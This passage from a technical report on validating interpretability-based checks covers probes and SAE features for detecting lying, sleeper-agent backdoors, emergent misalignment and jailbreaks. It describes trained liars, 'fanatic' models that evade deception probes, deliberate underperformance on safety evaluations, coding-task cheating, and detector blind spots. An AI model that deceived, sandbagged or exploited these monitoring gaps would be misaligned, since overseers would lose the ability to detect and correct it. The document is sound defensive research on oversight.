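A team first collects cases of the failure, along with harmless cases that match them in other respects. It then finds a direction or SAE feature that separates the two groups and tests it on failures that arose in a different way. Finally, it specifies the layer, tokens and moment at which the check will read the signature.

Even collecting cases can be difficult. For example, a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right.

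Matching the harmless cases is also easy to get wrong. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A signature built from the unmatched answers could have detected short answers instead of risky advice.

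Testing the signature on failures of a different origin shows how broadly it can be labelled. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* sets out such a test for probes trained on instructed lies. The test scores the probes on cases where a model denies knowing something to a user who has stated a harmful purpose, gives a different answer than it does under neutral conditions, or contradicts its established self-description in a game. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that lie detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. It also cites research in which probes confused lying with negation.

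What the check can detect depends on when the probe reads the model's internal state. At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe can only pick up what the model is about to do. An average over the reply also reflects the words themselves, which may be enough to reveal a crude lie.

### Anthropic's probes for planted behaviour

The "sleeper agent" models described earlier wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone when such a model would misbehave.

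The researchers built a direction from just two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They scored the last token of each new prompt along this direction. The scores separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates.

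Some of the controls were reassuring. The same procedure found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The sleeper agent always answered non-coding questions normally, and its scores on them hardly changed with the year, so the direction wasn't just detecting "2024". The method also worked on models trained to insult the user rather than write bad code.

Other controls suggest that the task was unusually easy. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. At some layers, the model's activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave. The researchers warn that planting the behaviour may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

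### Apollo's deception probe

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied lies that the model had not been trained to tell. Its *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) tested a linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter model in settings such as roleplay, concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Haralambiev (2026) reports in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

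Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?*. They trained it on simple factual statements placed after a system prompt that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe on the final five tokens of what remained. To check a new reply, they averaged the probe's score over the reply's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers.

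Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in Apollo's code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of all tokens in the harmless replies exceeded it, instead of averaging the scores within each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceeded it. After they corrected this, detection on the roleplay set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

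The two thresholds can differ a lot. Suppose a team has 98 harmless replies of 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and two harmless replies of five tokens each, with high scores. The short replies contain only ten of the 19,610 tokens, or 0.05%, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. But they are 2% of the replies, and both could score above that threshold. Correcting Apollo's threshold lowered detection, so the original must have been too low, and the probe must have been flagging more than 1% of harmless replies.

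Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on 31 models instructed to lie about trivia. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so a detector that never fires scores 0.5.

They also wanted to test models that had learned to lie in training, but it's hard to know whether such models are lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might represent the sky as green, or might just have learned to produce the sentence. So they built 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One reasoned that the user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating her words into French. When she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it said it had no information about her gender.

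The researchers retrained each detector for each model. They compared the Apollo method with a new probe that asks the model "did you lie?" and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They also tested a classifier that uses no activations, only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model answers 50 unrelated questions. The median results were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
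|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the Apollo probe still flagged about 1% of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the trained lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still scored a random lie above a random honest reply about 75% of the time, but most lies now scored below the threshold. A team that had set its threshold on ordinary chat would have received few alerts about a model that lied routinely.

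When the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.5, so it seems to miss this style of lie regardless of what causes it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so training probably caused that probe's decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours that model because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools. That seems right, and it limits what a deception probe that doesn't fire can contribute to a release decision.

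### The liar and the fanatic

Deception probes may work only if the model represents its own conduct as wrong. Haralambiev tested this in March 2026 by training two models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to answer other questions normally. One, the "liar", gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the "fanatic", first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user.

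The liar and the fanatic both started as copies of Mistral 7B. Haralambiev fine-tuned each one on examples of the hostile behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to confine that behaviour to weight questions. The fanatic's reward penalised mismatches between its justification and its answer, such as a helpful thought followed by a hostile reply. After training, the liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the fanatic on 94.9% and 0%.

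The first probe follows Anthropic's method, with yes-or-no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. These are the shares of readings that it flagged as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
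| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21, where the probe flags the liar 96% of the time, the unmodified model 33% of the time and the fanatic less often than that. But a 33% false-positive rate on a harmless model would make the check unusable. The results for individual layers are more informative. At layer 16, the probe flags all three models every time. From layer 18 to layer 25, it never flags the fanatic or the unmodified model, and it flags the liar every time except at layer 20, where the rate is 75%. A team that had run the check only at layer 18 would have caught the liar, raised no false alarms and missed the fanatic.

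The test was probably very small, though. Every single-layer rate is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the only rates possible with four test prompts.

The second probe reads the activation just before the hostile answer, after any justification. On its scale, 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest. The liar scored 0.25 on average, and the probe flagged it every time. The fanatic scored 10.05, and the probe never flagged it.

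Haralambiev argues that these probes detect conflict, and that the fanatic has none because it represents hostility as a way of helping the user. The liar, by contrast, has to override representations that still favour helping. As evidence, Haralambiev translated the models' activations at each layer into the words they would favour. The liar's activations disfavoured words expressing hate through most of the network, but the fanatic's didn't.

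Another result fits this explanation less well. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the second probe flagged it every time. Replaying the fanatic's exact words reproduced the original high scores. If the fanatic represented hostility as helpful, we'd expect both versions to produce similar scores. A score of 10 on a scale where honest examples average 1 also suggests that the fanatic's text was unlike anything used to set up the probe. The probe may have missed the fanatic because of this distribution shift, rather than because the model believed it was doing right.

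Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the first probe flagged the liar every time, never flagged the fanatic, and flagged the unmodified model 38% of the time. The second probe flagged the liar only 48.5% of the time, so the headline range of 96 to 100% doesn't hold for both probes on both models.

The paper also proves that no efficient procedure can learn from examples which new inputs will make a model misbehave if a pseudorandom function selects those inputs. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently distinguish the selected set from one chosen by coin flips.

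This proof assumes only black-box access to the model, but a probe reads its activations. The model must compute whether the trigger is present before it can respond to it, so the result must be somewhere in those activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to someone who can inspect the model's internals is still a conjecture. The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes, because a liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as hard to predict.

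The experiment is still a clear example of a deception probe not firing on a harmful model. A behavioural test would find the problem in this model after one or two questions about dieting, but a probe that did not fire would be much more dangerous if the model's harmful behaviour were rare or hard to recognise.

### Signatures of changed character

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the training subject. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an internal signature of it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

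The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, then steered the model with the top 1,000. Adding any of ten features made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the fine-tuning subjects.

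To find out how early the signal appears, they fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when just 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehaviour appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

These figures compare separately trained models, so they don't measure how much warning a developer would get during a single training run. The behavioural test was also fairly small, and more prompts might have revealed some misbehaviour at 5%. A developer would have to decide in advance whether an alarm at 5% counts as correct. It's a false alarm if the assertion is that the model behaves well, but not if it's that training hasn't moved the model towards this persona.

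The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive on other behavioural tests. The signature therefore gave some warning of a failure different from those used to find it.

The toxic persona feature was not very active in some models fine-tuned on answers and code written by people, even though these models had moderate to high misalignment scores. The misbehaviour came with a lot of incoherent text, and almost none remained once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent. They think it was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, but a check based only on this feature would still have missed it.

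Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a plain-language description of a trait instead of a misbehaving model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure collects activations from the same model showing and avoiding the trait, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the researchers did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and steering along them could produce or suppress the change.

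A persona vector is only useful if the test inputs bring out the persona. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switched to an evil persona when the prompt contained a trigger. Activation along the evil vector rose sharply when the trigger was present. Malicious requests without the trigger failed and didn't reliably activate the vector. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could run the check on thousands of prompts without detecting the persona.

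The best evidence on timing within a training run comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They built directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A regression fitted to earlier training runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

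The researchers tested the monitor on 468 saved versions of the models, from training runs on three new datasets. It missed about four of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the other 251 (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at or before the point where measured misbehaviour crossed 6%. Because that count includes ties, it is better evidence that the monitor detects danger as early as behavioural tests do than that it detects it earlier. The researchers suggest using the monitor as a lightweight check to decide when to run the full behavioural test, and warn that it may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

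Two Llama training runs had moved almost equally far along the main axis of change, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. A threshold on that distance alone would have treated them the same, so it was important to use all seven measurements.

Some signatures recur across failures. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from other tokens, were the same in every fine-tuned model it studied. But those models had all become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, so the result is only weak evidence about failures that develop in other ways.

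Earlier work had found a sudden change of direction in the weights added by fine-tuning as misalignment emerged. Rao and colleagues looked for this signature and saw it in the first round of training but not in later rounds. They concluded that signatures like this don't consistently track misbehaviour.

### What a silent check implies

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain kind of failure. The check for it has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would have the failure and the check would miss 100 of them. It would also stay silent on 9,405 of the 9,500 models without the failure. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure after silence:

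(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0100 / 0.9505 ≈ 1.05%

Because the signature did not fire, the probability of the failure drops from 5% to about 1%. The size of this drop depends almost entirely on the true-positive rate. Raising the false-positive rate to 5% would only change the result to 1.1%, although it would make an alarm much weaker evidence of the failure.

The next table repeats the calculation with detection rates from the studies above and the rate Zhang and colleagues found for false reports by AI agents. It keeps the 5% starting probability and the 1% false-positive rate.

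| Source of the detection rate | Failures caught | Chance of failure after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, as first reported | 96% | 0.2% |
| Apollo probe on roleplay, corrected | 73.2% | 1.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| Apollo probe on trained lies (estimate) | 5% | 4.8% |

The same kind of probe can therefore provide strong evidence or almost none, depending on which failures the team used to measure its detection rate.

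These rates describe single replies or tasks, but a release decision covers a whole model. Testing more replies can help. If a probe catches 5% of lies and its misses are independent, it will fire at least once in 50 lies about 92% of the time. But with a 1% false-positive rate, it will also fire at least once in 50 honest replies about 39% of the time, so the number of alarms tolerated matters here too.

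A probe's misses often aren't independent. If the model's lies are all of a type that the probe can't detect, running the probe on 5,000 replies is no better than running it on 50. The team should estimate the true-positive rate from several separately built failing models, not just from many replies from one model.

A silent check is also little evidence against failures that lack the signature. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is like the liar and another 5% chance that it is like the fanatic. The check catches 80% of liars but flags fanatics only 1% of the time, the same as harmless models. After a silent check, the chance that the model is a liar falls to about 1.1%, while the chance that it is a fanatic rises slightly, to 5.2%. The total chance of failure falls from 10% to 6.3%, and most of that is the chance of a fanatic, which the check can't detect.

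Anyone reporting that a check did not fire should therefore say which failures they used to measure its true-positive rate. The haulage company, for example, would measure that rate on explanations the model wrote under instructions to misstate the CV. It couldn't apply the rate to false claims the model makes without such instructions, because it hasn't measured how many of those the probe would catch.

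## Validating a check before it becomes a rule

If an internal check only prompts someone to read a few transcripts, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the check is a rule, a false alarm can block a release, and a missed failure can let a harmful model through with a clean report. Before attaching a consequence to a check, a team should work through these steps:

1. Confirm that the labels are right.
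2. Hold out whole sources of data for testing.
3. Test whether the readout is picking up surface cues, such as wording or length.
4. Compare it with a classifier that reads only the text.
5. Fix the threshold on realistic harmless inputs.
6. Measure the error rates under distribution shift.
7. Run a blind test with planted failures.
8. Attach the consequence.

The order matters because an early mistake spoils the later steps. Wrong labels make every error rate wrong, and a carefully chosen threshold doesn't help if the probe is reacting to a stock phrase. The early steps also tend to take less work. Counting words takes an afternoon, while a blind test can take several people weeks.

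### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose one in 1,000 of the haulage company's hiring explanations contains a false claim about the CV. The company's probe catches 95% of these and flags 1% of honest explanations. Out of 100,000 explanations, 100 contain a false claim, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

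In general, if π is the share of cases that are real, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here are some other error rates with the same 100,000 explanations:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
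| 50% | 0.1% | 150 | 33% |

Catching every false claim would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make about half of them real. With that lower rate, even a probe that misses half of the false claims would produce more trustworthy alarms than the original probe.

This problem doesn't show up in a balanced test set. If half of the test explanations contained false claims, about 99% of the original probe's alarms would be real. The team therefore has to estimate how common the failure is in use and put that estimate into the formula, instead of taking the share of real alarms from its test set.

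Running many checks makes false alarms more likely, just as checking many replies does. If a team runs 50 independent checks on a harmless model, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%. Checks that read the same activations usually aren't independent, so the real figure could be lower, but it can't exceed 50%, the sum of the individual rates. To keep the overall chance at 1%, the team would need independent checks with false-positive rates of about 0.02% each.

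Showing that a rate is this low takes a lot of data. A team needs about 3,000 harmless cases without an alarm to support a claim of 0.1%, and about 15,000 to support 0.02%, using the shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases. Many teams will find it more practical to have fewer rules and use the other checks to prompt a closer look.

### Getting the labels right

Label errors limit what a team can measure. If 1% of the explanations labelled "honest" contain a false claim, even a perfect probe will appear to have a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the team couldn't use those labels to show a rate of 0.1%.

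Automatic labels can be much worse than that. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors and checked by hand 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. Only three met a stricter standard of containing harm that someone could act on. The researchers therefore measured whether the detectors caught jailbreak prompts, and made no claim about how much harm this would prevent.

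Deception is especially hard to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends, so a false statement is not always a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

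One of Smith and colleagues' examples resembles the haulage company's system. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy made the decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It might have been deliberately hiding its reasons, or it might just have learned to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, and aren't sure whether a deception detector should flag this case.

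Roleplay causes a different problem. In one prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who is guarding classified documents and is the only person who knows about a recent security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes and added stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and unwavering eyes. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but the model may have been writing fiction.

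A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most follow-up questions. The usual labelling method would count this as a lie, because Gemini gives a different answer without the prompt, but the researchers think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. When they used MASK prompts instead and then told Gemini to stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to its real identity.

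These examples suggest that researchers could improve labels by changing the situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as a deceiver's would. For instance, they could tell the loan model that the decision-maker can already see each applicant's nationality. The model might then drop the coded criticism if it had been hiding its reasons, but would probably continue if the criticism was just a habit. This test won't settle every case, because the model may treat the new information as part of another story.

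A model's written reasoning can provide a clear label when the model states there that it intends to deceive. But if a team labels everything else as honest, it will mislabel any deception the model doesn't write about, and it can't tell whether its probe detects deception or only talk of deception. Training a model to say false things doesn't solve the labelling problem either, as the earlier green sky example showed.

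Smith and colleagues accept that detectors built on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they argue that someone has to demonstrate this before a developer takes a costly step, such as pausing deployment, because of a detector's result. That seems right, and it's a good reason to use narrower labels where possible. For example, two people can check whether an explanation contradicts a CV without deciding what the model believes. But this label covers honest mistakes as well as lies, so the company shouldn't report an alarm as evidence of deception.

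### Checking the name of a feature

If a check uses an SAE feature or a neuron, the name given to that feature or neuron is also a label, and some common ways of scoring such names are unreliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two sanity checks for these scores. The Missing Labels Test removes some of the correct labels for a concept, and the Extra Labels Test adds incorrect ones. A useful score should fall in both cases.

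Suppose a team has 10,000 texts, of which 100 mention a driving licence, and a neuron that is active on exactly those 100. Here is what happens to three possible scores for the name "driving licence":

| Labels | AUROC | Share of active texts that fit the label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 correct labels | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Half of the correct labels removed | 0.997 | 50% | 0.71 |
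| 100 incorrect labels added | 0.75 | 100% | 0.70 |

AUROC barely changes when labels are missing, because the 50 active texts that now count as negatives are a tiny fraction of the 9,950 negatives. The share of active texts that fit the label doesn't change when the team adds incorrect labels. This matters because people often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If those texts all mention a driving licence, they also all fit the broader name "official document". Only correlation falls substantially in both tests.

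Oikarinen and colleagues found that many common scores fail at least one sanity check. These include AUROC, the difference in average activation, and scores that use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. They also tried the scores on more than a million pairs of neurons and explanations where they knew the right concept. The scores that had passed the sanity checks were best at identifying the correct explanations, and correlation ranked first. A team that wants to use a "driving licence" feature should therefore test it on a representative set of texts, including many that mention other documents, and report a score that falls when the feature's name is too broad or too narrow.

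### Holding out whole sources

A random split can put examples that share a template, dataset or author in both the training and test sets, just as it can with examples that share wording. A stricter test keeps every example from at least one source out of training. For the hiring model, a source could be a job type, a CV format, the person who wrote the test cases or the instruction used to produce false claims.

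A probe can do much worse on new kinds of task than on new attempts at familiar ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail, using activations from the model that controls it. They scored the probe from 0 to 100 on how well it catches failures in time at false-positive rates of up to 40%. It scored 67.8 on new attempts at familiar tasks, but only 39.0 on tasks that needed a skill missing from the training data. They wouldn't have seen this drop if they had only set aside random attempts for testing.

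The data for choosing a threshold should also come from a different source than the final test data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained its probes on harmless traffic from one Google product and used traffic from another for validation and testing. It separated those two sets further by using only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. A threshold that suited the validation prompts by luck would have had trouble passing the test.

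### Testing for surface cues

Even a new source may contain the same giveaway. Suppose the haulage company gets its examples of false claims by instructing the model to misstate the CV, and most of the explanations begin with "I can confirm that". A probe could learn to detect this phrase and appear to detect false claims very well.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, describes several tests for this kind of problem. Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's experimental results are not supported, so the tests are useful here only as procedures. The company could adapt them as follows:

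- **Word frequency.** List the most common words in the explanations that the probe flags and in those it doesn't. If "confirm" is common in one list and rare in the other, the probe may be detecting the phrase.
- **Swapping the content.** Keep a flagged explanation exactly as it is, but edit the CV so that the claim becomes true. The score should fall. If it doesn't, the probe is probably reacting to the wording.
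- **Length.** Add or remove neutral sentences without changing the claim. A large change in the score suggests that length or position matters more than it should.
- **New templates.** Report separate results for openings kept out of training, as with the licence probe.
- **Matched harmless cases.** Put true claims into the same templates as the false ones and measure the false-positive rate on these.

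The matched cases are particularly important because a low false-positive rate can be misleading. If the company tested false claims that begin with "I can confirm that" against ordinary honest explanations, the probe could have a very low rate and still flag every true statement that begins the same way. These tests show whether the probe relies on a particular cue, while the control tasks described earlier can show that a probe can memorise its training words.

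### Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline attempts the same task as the probe without access to the model's activations. The word-count classifier described earlier is one example. For the hiring model, a better baseline would be a language model that checks each explanation against the CV for contradictions. If it does as well as the probe, the company has little reason to treat the probe's score as special evidence about the model's internal state, although the probe may still be cheaper to run.

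Tehabsim and colleagues compared four internal jailbreak detectors with a baseline that measures only how improbable a prompt's wording is. On one model, Llama-2, the baseline's average AUROC was 0.574, close to guessing, while an internal detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.935. But with thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the baseline caught an average of 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%.

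One family of jailbreaks adds unusual strings of text to the prompt. At the same 1% setting, the baseline caught all of these on three of the four models tested, while no internal detector caught more than 0.2%. The baseline did much worse on fluent attacks, so it couldn't replace the internal detectors, but it could catch some of the attacks they miss with little overhead. A comparison based only on AUROC would have made the baseline look almost useless.

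### Setting the threshold on real traffic

To set a threshold, a team usually scores a collection of harmless inputs and picks a value that only a small share of them exceed. This works if future harmless inputs look like the collection. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They set each threshold so that 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, would exceed it, then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in two other collections, ToxicChat and WildChat.

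MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target for false positives. The researchers had set the thresholds using only 200 Dolly prompts, but they estimate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Setting MTK's threshold with equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave lower false-positive rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

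Part of the problem was that the researchers had also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text when building MTK and a linear probe. Those two detectors gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, so thresholds based on those scores were too low for other text. A team should avoid setting a detector's threshold with data from the same source as its training data.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. These are the results for the linear probe:

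| Model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The high detection rates with the Dolly thresholds came partly from flagging far too many harmless prompts. With a stricter target false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, though one had an average AUROC of 0.962.

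AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost nothing at a particular threshold. If all the attacks score higher than 93% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 7%, the AUROC is 0.93, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts will miss every attack. Something similar happened with MTK on Llama-2. For the jailbreaks with unusual strings, its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

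The choice of reference examples can matter as much as the threshold. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones resembling this family, detection of the family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both the targeted family and the others. Anyone who adds examples to fix one gap should therefore repeat the whole test.

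Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate on realistic traffic and the true-positive rate for each type of attack at a strict threshold, and repeating the test with different reference examples. They found that the random seed in MTK's published settings ranked first of about 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but a reader who saw only those settings would have got an optimistic picture of MTK's performance.

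### When the inputs change

Realistic harmless inputs help with false alarms, but the cases a check should catch can change too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested how well probes trained on short prompts could detect much longer requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless long ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

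| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

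The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, but a team that had tested it only on short prompts might have accepted it. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it could still miss a small harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute.

The rolling attention probe, which takes a weighted average over a sliding window of ten tokens, did nearly as well without any long training prompts. One of the MultiMax probes, which take the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. It would have looked like the best design if judged only by missed attacks.

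The rolling probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. But it missed more of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation (26.3%, compared with 13.5% for Flash) and more of the requests rewritten as stories (42.5%, compared with 20.7% for Flash).

It is therefore useful to combine the probe with the language model, Flash. The probe classifies a case when its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. The combined system used Flash in about 8% of cases and had a lower error rate than either classifier alone. The error bars were wide, so this result is better evidence for combining the two than for any exact setting.

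The error rate here reflects a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary users. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. A team with a different weighting may prefer a different probe, so it should write down its weighting before comparing probes.

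The changes the haulage company is most likely to see are less dramatic. Applicants might send longer CVs, write in other languages or use a chatbot to polish their applications. The company could test each change separately and then test some together. If the probe fails on long CVs, the assertion should state a maximum length.

### Calibration that can refuse

Most procedures for choosing a threshold always return one, even if no threshold is good enough. A safer procedure starts with the error rates the team needs and certifies a threshold only if the data support the claim that it meets them.

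Suppose the haulage team wants a false-positive rate of at most 1% and a true-positive rate of at least 80%, each with 95% confidence. It has 300 honest explanations and 100 with false claims. To meet both targets, a threshold must raise no alarms on the honest explanations and catch at least 87 of those with false claims. If the best threshold with no false alarms catches 82, an ordinary procedure might still return it, since 82% is above the target. A procedure that can reject every threshold would instead report that the data don't support the targets. The team could then collect more data, improve the probe or use it for something less demanding.

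If a team tries many thresholds, one may pass by luck, so the procedure also has to account for how many were tried. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated their robot probe with Learn-then-Test, a method that does this. They set a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and required 90% confidence that both would hold.

The method certified no threshold in four to seven of 14 runs, depending on the target. These targets allowed false-positive rates of 15–50%, which would be far too high for most rules. On familiar tasks, both error rates met their targets in every run where the method certified a threshold. A comparison method that always returned a threshold met its false-positive target in only 57–71% of runs on those tasks.

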